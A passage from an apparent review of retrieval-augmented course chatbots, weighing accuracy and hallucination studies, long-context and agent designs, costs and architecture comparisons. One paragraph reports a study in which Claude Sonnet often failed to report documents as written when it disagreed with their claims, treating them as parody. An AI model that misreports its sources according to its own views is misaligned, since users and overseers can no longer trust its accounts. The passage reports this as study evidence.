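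| A test with 440 of 500 answers right | 88% | 85–91% |
| British Columbia 2023: 8 of 79 answers wrong or harmful | 10% | 5–19% |
| British Columbia 2024: 28 of 451 answers wrong or harmful | 6% | 4–9% |

An assistant that declined correctly in seven out of eight cases could therefore be one that almost always does so or one that does so about half the time. The test does show that the assistant can decline, and the researchers learned from the one failure what kind of question to look at next.

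According to Gray and Hobbs, *An LLM-Driven Chatbot in Higher Education for Databases and Information Systems* (Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports 88% accuracy against course content for MoodleBot, a chatbot for a databases course. That is much higher than the 67% in British Columbia, but as with the two invented tests in the table, the figure's reliability depends on the number of questions behind it. The two percentages also measure different things. Comparing answers with course content reveals little about how a chatbot handles questions the content doesn't cover, and those questions seem to have caused much of the trouble in British Columbia.

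The intervals for the two years in British Columbia overlap, so the fall in wrong answers from 10% to 6% could be chance. The rise in helpful answers is a little larger than chance would usually produce.

A course team needs about 170 test questions to measure a success rate of around 88% to within 5 percentage points. This margin only accounts for chance in which questions were picked. It doesn't correct for questions unlike those students ask, or for lenient marking.

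### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research software have far larger budgets than a course team, and lawyers expect the software's citations to be right. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 questions and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so their hallucination rate combines inaccurate and ungrounded answers.

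Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43%. With about 200 questions, the confidence intervals for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw are roughly 12–23% and 27–40%, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. A third legal product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. The hallucination rate alone would not have shown this difference.

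These rates come from 2024 products tested on deliberately difficult questions, some with a false premise. Students' questions about homework rules are mostly easier, but publishers maintain their legal databases much more carefully than most teachers maintain a course folder. Since the tools still failed with those databases, retrieval from a well-kept corpus is not enough on its own to prevent errors.

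Later work found more favourable results when people used such tools. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had law students complete legal tasks with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained roughly as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced some. The study counted the errors left in finished work, after students had a chance to remove them. Trained law students are probably better at spotting a false citation than first-year students are at spotting a wrong formula.

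### What researchers measure

Swacha and Gracel (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Chatbots for Education*, identified 47 papers on such chatbots. They call hallucinations the main barrier to using language-model chatbots in education. Their starting view that RAG overcomes hallucinations is too optimistic, given the results from Bursa, Maastricht and British Columbia.

Of the eight studies in the first table, five report some measure of correctness, two measure only grounding, and the Beacon study reports only opinions. Eight studies are too few to represent the field, and they provide less evidence than that number suggests. The British Columbia study is the only one in which people who knew the course marked answers to questions that students had asked for their own purposes. None of the eight had people check the same answers for both accuracy and grounding.

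In the Beacon study, 14 of 15 students agreed that the answers matched the module's materials, and 13 agreed that the source references made them trust the answers more. Several also reported inaccurate or confusing replies, and one lecturer got the assistant to write C++ code by asking it to adapt its pseudocode. Gray and Hobbs acknowledge that nobody independently checked the answers. The students' agreement is good evidence that they would use Beacon, but approval is weak evidence of accuracy, since the Maastricht students gave their highest ratings in a case where most of them ended up with the wrong answer.

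Some high accuracy figures measure a task other than answering questions. Vetluzhskikh and Alam report 96.5% accuracy for RAGent on 400 questions, but this is its accuracy at sorting them into those the course material answers, those that need the instructor, and those unrelated to the course.

The 96.5% accuracy is doubtful even as a measure of how well RAGent sorts questions. It means 14 errors, and under the usual definitions, the reported precision of 97.5% and recall of 99.0% fit that total only if RAGent wrongly accepted ten irrelevant questions and correctly rejected at most three. The paper describes the test set as balanced between questions inside and outside the course, so either the set contained hardly any outside questions despite this description, or the metrics were calculated in an unusual way. In either case, the 96.5% doesn't show that RAGent can recognise a question it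 should decline.

The figure of 1.9 wrong answers per session is closer to what a teacher wants to know, but the paper doesn't report how many questions a session contained. With ten questions the error rate would be 19%, and with forty it would be about 5%. The students still rated the assistant 7.85 out of 10 on average, and 94 of the 125 wanted it in the course.

Other researchers test on public data instead of course questions. *Answering Students' Questions on Course Forums Using Multiple Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang and Singh, 2025) describes a system designed for course forums at the University of New South Wales but evaluated on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require combining information from several documents. Such a test can help compare methods, but it doesn't include deadlines, local conventions or outdated syllabuses.

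Even an accurate assistant may not help students learn, because they can take its answers and skip the work that would have taught them the material. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Access to a GPT-4o tutor that retrieved from course materials chosen by the instructors lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course and by 0.29 across all courses, though the second estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

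## Would a stronger model, a longer context or an agent remove the errors?

Most of the course assistants in these studies used small or old models, searched once per question and gave the model a few chunks. Many current models are far stronger, can read a million tokens at once and can run their own searches. These abilities remove some errors, but they can't recover a table that the converter scrambled or a rule that nobody wrote down.

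### Stronger models

The VELD-QA test on long documents showed that newer models are less easily distracted by irrelevant pages. But a model can get better at answering questions without getting better at keeping to its documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Google, December 2025) scores models separately on answering from a supplied document, from memory and with a search tool. Its margins of error are 1.6 to 3.3 points.

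| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first overall because of its memory and search scores. When given a document, it scored five points below its predecessor and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model with much less knowledge. These models all have successors now, so the order has probably changed.

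A much larger model does not necessarily make fewer errors. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gave models the correct passages and counted the answers that those passages did not support, using 2,989 answers for each model and prompt. Gemma 4, a model with 4 billion parameters that can run on a portable device, gave unsupported answers 2.6% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the prompt. A Qwen model about a hundred times larger did so 1.0% to 3.7% of the time, and Gemma 3n, another small model, did so 6.3% to 6.7% of the time. A course team might therefore halve this kind of error by switching from one small model to another.

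A stronger model also has more knowledge of its own, which it may use instead of the documents. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a competition entry on scientific questions, compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a pipeline that checks its passages and corrects its citations. The two models scored higher on the official leaderboard. But when the context contained a lot of irrelevant text, they answered mostly from memory and their faithfulness fell sharply, while the pipeline's was 0.784. GPT-5.5 was good at picking out the relevant documents, but the details of its answers typically came from elsewhere. This does little harm in general science, where the model's memory is good, but a course's late penalty given from memory would be a guess.

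Models may also override a source that they consider wrong. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet reported 99.0% of official-sounding documents as written when it agreed with their claims, and 66.7% when it did not. With step-by-step reasoning, the second figure fell to 10.3%, because the model often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. Some of these documents made safety claims, to which a developer may want the model to object. A teacher's instruction to divide by *n* is less alarming, and in the earlier test with altered facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always followed the supplied sentence. A course with unusual conventions should still retest them after every change of model, including an upgrade.

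Shapiro and Lindemann tried larger local models in CourseChat, their tutor for business students, but measured only response time and whether answers to twelve test questions contained the expected keywords and citations. A 12-billion-parameter model passed both checks and took 1.24 times as long as the 8-billion-parameter model in use. Teachers have not yet compared the answers, so the trial doesn't show that a larger model answers better.

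### Reading everything instead of searching

If a model can read a million tokens, the pipeline could skip the search and give it all 500,000 tokens of the statistics course. This removes several errors. No splitter cuts a rule in half, and no top-k limit leaves out four of the six weeks on regression. The context always includes the teacher's remark about dividing by *n*, along with the textbook's formula. It also includes both syllabuses, but with their title pages, so the model can identify which year each one covers.

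The old objection to a longer context is that models overlook text in the middle of it, an effect Nelson Liu and colleagues described in 2023 as "lost in the middle". Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, confirmed it for most of the models they tested. They gave models about 100 documents, 93,000 tokens in total, and asked for a summary, with citations, of what the documents contained on one subject. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20%, compared with the researchers' estimate of 56% for humans. Pipelines with a search step usually cited better but left out more of the points.

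Newer models are much better at finding a fact in a long text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, answered every question about the 46 short documents in the LIMIT test. But they still have difficulty with harder tasks. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests models on questions about whole online discussion threads placed in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0%, GPT-5 58.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.3%. Step-by-step reasoning raised these scores to 66.7%, 60.8% and 61.2%. The questions may be difficult at any length, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the length of the threads.

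Long inputs seem to make it harder for a model to decline to answer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig tested open-weight models with trap questions, which tempt a model to invent an answer. With 32,000 tokens of text, only 7 of 35 models invented answers to fewer than 10% of these questions, even at each model's best temperature setting. With 128,000 tokens, 5 of 26 did. Most models got worse as the text grew, though a few improved. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since the best one, GLM 4.5, invented answers to only 1.19% of the questions at the shorter length. The statistics corpus is about four times as long as the 128,000-token input.

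Price is the more obvious obstacle. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and 200 students ask 50 questions each. The table excludes the cost of the replies.

| What the model reads | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Cost of 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two default LlamaIndex chunks | 2,048 | $0.004 | $41 |
| The 2026 syllabus | 3,000 | $0.006 | $60 |
| The textbook | 260,000 | $0.52 | $5,200 |
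| The whole corpus | 500,000 | $1.00 | $10,000 |
| The whole corpus, at a tenth of the price for repeated text | 500,000 | $0.10 | $1,000 |

The last row reflects a discount many providers give when a request begins with the same text as a recent one. They usually keep the text only for a limited time, so a student's question at four in the morning may cost the full price.

For most courses, including some documents in every prompt and retrieving from the rest looks better than including everything or retrieving everything. Including the 2026 syllabus costs less than a cent per question, so the pipeline can add it to every prompt, along with a page of the teacher's conventions, and search only the textbook, slides and transcripts. The most harmful errors, those about rules and marks, would then no longer depend on the retriever, though staff would still have to supply the right syllabus.

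### An index written in plain text

A third design, besides reading everything or searching small chunks, is to have a model read the document once, in advance, and write an organised set of notes. *Rethinking Document Indexing for LLM-based Analysis* (Pham, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind called Periplus. Its notes have a summary of the whole document at the top, then categories, such as characters and events for a screenplay, and then a short page for each subject, with links to the passages it came from.

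To answer a question, a model reads the top summary and then short descriptions of the branches, choosing the relevant ones until it has collected enough pages. If these pages don't contain the answer, it goes back to the linked source passages, as it did for 18% of questions.

Pham and colleagues tested Periplus on 885 questions about 30 screenplays, with GPT-5 building the index and writing the answers. Periplus answered 59.7% correctly, compared with 56.0% for putting the whole screenplay in the prompt and 45.1% for an ordinary search over chunks. The difference between Periplus and the whole screenplay may be partly chance, but Periplus used only about 5,000 tokens per question instead of 41,000. On 410 questions about contracts, which have numbered clauses and more local questions, ordinary search scored 56.6%, close to Periplus's 57.9%. A textbook chapter is probably somewhere between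 a screenplay and a contract.

Building the index used roughly five to seven times as many tokens as the documents contained. At that rate, indexing the statistics textbook would take 1.3 to 1.8 million tokens, or about $3 to $4 at the price above. The true figure would probably be higher, because the second pass over the text also rereads the notes made so far.

The Periplus prototype handles one document at a time and does not yet have a way to update its index or delete from it. Its mistakes on contracts mostly involved exact values: its notes kept a clause's heading but dropped the terms. In a syllabus, this could mean keeping "Late homework" and losing "5%". If a document gives two values for one fact, the index keeps the first it finds, so it would miss a teacher's correction later in the same transcript. Periplus therefore looks more promising for a textbook than for a syllabus, which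 is short enough to read in full.

### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent can search, read the results and search again. Suppose a student asks, "What do I lose if I hand in homework 4 on Tuesday?" A first search finds the late penalty but not the deadline. An agent can then search the calendar for the deadline, whereas an ordinary pipeline would have to answer without it.

Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, describe such a loop in detail:

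1. A model splits the question into up to four searches.
2. The retriever fetches five passages for each search, and the model discards the irrelevant ones.
3. The model lists the facts that the answer needs and marks those that the passages confirm.
4. If a fact is missing, the model writes new searches for it and returns to step 2, for up to three rounds.
5. The generator answers from the collected passages.

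They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four public sets, using Llama 3 8B for every step. Questions in the first three sets need facts from several Wikipedia articles, while TriviaQA questions need only a single fact. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

| Question set | Ordinary pipeline | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
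| HotpotQA | 59.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 36.9 | 41.4 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 48.6 |
| MuSiQue | 38.0 | 41.8 | 46.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| TriviaQA | 79.5 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 83.7 |

Most of the gain from repeating the search comes from the second round. On the three sets of questions that need several articles, accuracy held steady or rose from the third round to the fourth. Aghajani Asl and colleagues still conclude that a fourth round makes answers worse, because a model that ranked the answers side by side preferred those from two or three rounds. That ranking may reflect something other than correctness. Three rounds used about 17,300 tokens and eight model calls per HotpotQA question, which would cost about 3.5 cents at $2 per million tokens. This is far cheaper than reading the whole corpus, but the student has to wait for several calls in a row.

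The loop also adds new errors. Aghajani Asl and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers by cause, 50 from each question set, using a language model and human checks. Retrieval caused 32.5% and generation 31.0%. The remaining 36.5% came from decisions that an ordinary pipeline doesn't make. Most of these, 24.5% of all errors, came from step 3, where the model misread the evidence or stopped searching too early. Splitting the question badly, for example by accepting a false premise in it, caused 9.0%. Writing new searches and discarding passages caused 1.5% each.

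Many of the retrieval errors concerned facts that were not in the corpus, so more searches would not find them. On the Minecraft questions described earlier, extra searches often made models less likely to decline to answer when the answer was missing.

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides useful categories for failed agent runs, classifying each run by its earliest error. The researchers used Qwen3.5-Plus to label 3,131 failed runs from three agents, then tried to repair each run from the point where it went wrong. The examples are from the invented statistics course.

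| Error | Example | Share of failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: right answer, wrong form | "Five percent" where the test expects "5%" | 12.0% | 39.5% |
| Reasoning: enough evidence, wrong conclusion | The agent finds a Monday deadline but counts Tuesday as two days late | 13.4% | 24.1% |
| Retriever: good search, missing evidence | A search for "late homework penalty" returns only reminder slides | 52.2% | 17.1% |
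| Search: the agent looks for the wrong thing | The agent assumes the student means the project and searches for its late penalty | 22.4% | 13.1% |

So the agent itself misdirected more than a fifth of these runs, and those were the hardest to repair. The last two categories are hard to tell apart, though. A smaller model that Jiao and colleagues trained to reproduce the labels matched only 62% of those for search errors.

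Overall, the repairs fixed 20.1% of the failures. In the tests with Qwen3-8B, rerunning the agent from the start fixed 10% to 17%, depending on the agent, and the targeted repairs fixed 20% to 23%. Both methods started from runs that reference answers had shown to be wrong. A live assistant has no reference answers, so it would first need a way to recognise its bad answers.

Agents can improve grounding as well as accuracy. *MuninAI* (2026), a system that research groups can run on their own machines, compared an agent with a plain pipeline that retrieved five abstracts. With the agent, the share of claims that the retrieved text supported rose from 0.29 to 0.63 for one Qwen model and from 0.28 to 0.54 for another, but more than a third of the claims still had no support. The agent also collected 26 to 38 passages, and a claim made from memory is more likely to be supported by chance when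 there are 30 passages than when there are five. When the log left out passages from some stages, the comparison showed no difference, so a team that wants to check an agent's grounding has to store every passage the agent retrieved.

### Six architectures compared

In *Evaluating RAG approaches for Question Answering*, Agosti, D'Errico and colleagues used LlamaIndex to compare several of these designs on four PDFs about AI, 161 pages in total. They scored context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance with TruLens, then combined the three scores by taking the cube root of their product. They ran 15 variants of six architectures, usually with GPT-4o mini as the generator. The table gives the variant of each architecture with the highest average.

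| Architecture | Names and dates | Concepts | Mixed questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph (a network of facts that a model extracts) | 0.917 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.848 |
| Ordinary search, three chunks of 1,024 tokens | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.814 |
| Agent that chooses among search tools | 0.821 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Small chunks with the surrounding text | 0.627 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.779 |
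| Whole corpus in the prompt (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.719 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| Small chunks merged into larger ones | 0.668 | 0.777 | 0.748 | 0.731 |

Agosti and colleagues conclude that the knowledge graph is the best all-round choice and that ordinary search often does worse than the more elaborate methods. The averages only weakly support the second conclusion, since ordinary search ties with the agent and beats two of the other elaborate designs.

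The low place of the whole corpus is largely an artefact. With no search to score, the researchers set its context relevance to 0.5, so even a perfect system could reach only

(1 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.794

On groundedness alone, Gemini given the whole corpus scored highest of all 15 variants on concepts (0.974) and mixed questions (0.952), but among the lowest on names and dates (0.768). The other architectures used a different generator, so the model may explain part of these differences.

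Another problem is that the researchers picked the 15 variants from about 230 trials, or about 38 per architecture, and mention no separate questions for the final comparison. If 38 settings of one architecture were equally good and chance moved each score with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would typically score about 0.04 too high, which is more than the 0.034 gap between the knowledge graph and ordinary search. Selection probably inflated every architecture's score, but not necessarily by the same amount. The number of questions is also unclear, because five on each of four documents make 20 per category, while the paper gives 60.

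The knowledge graph beat the agent by almost 0.1 on names and dates. That lead is harder to attribute to chance, and it makes sense for questions about links between named things. It is a reason to try a graph on a corpus full of such facts. But TruLens didn't compare the answers with reference answers, so the study can't show which architecture was most often right.
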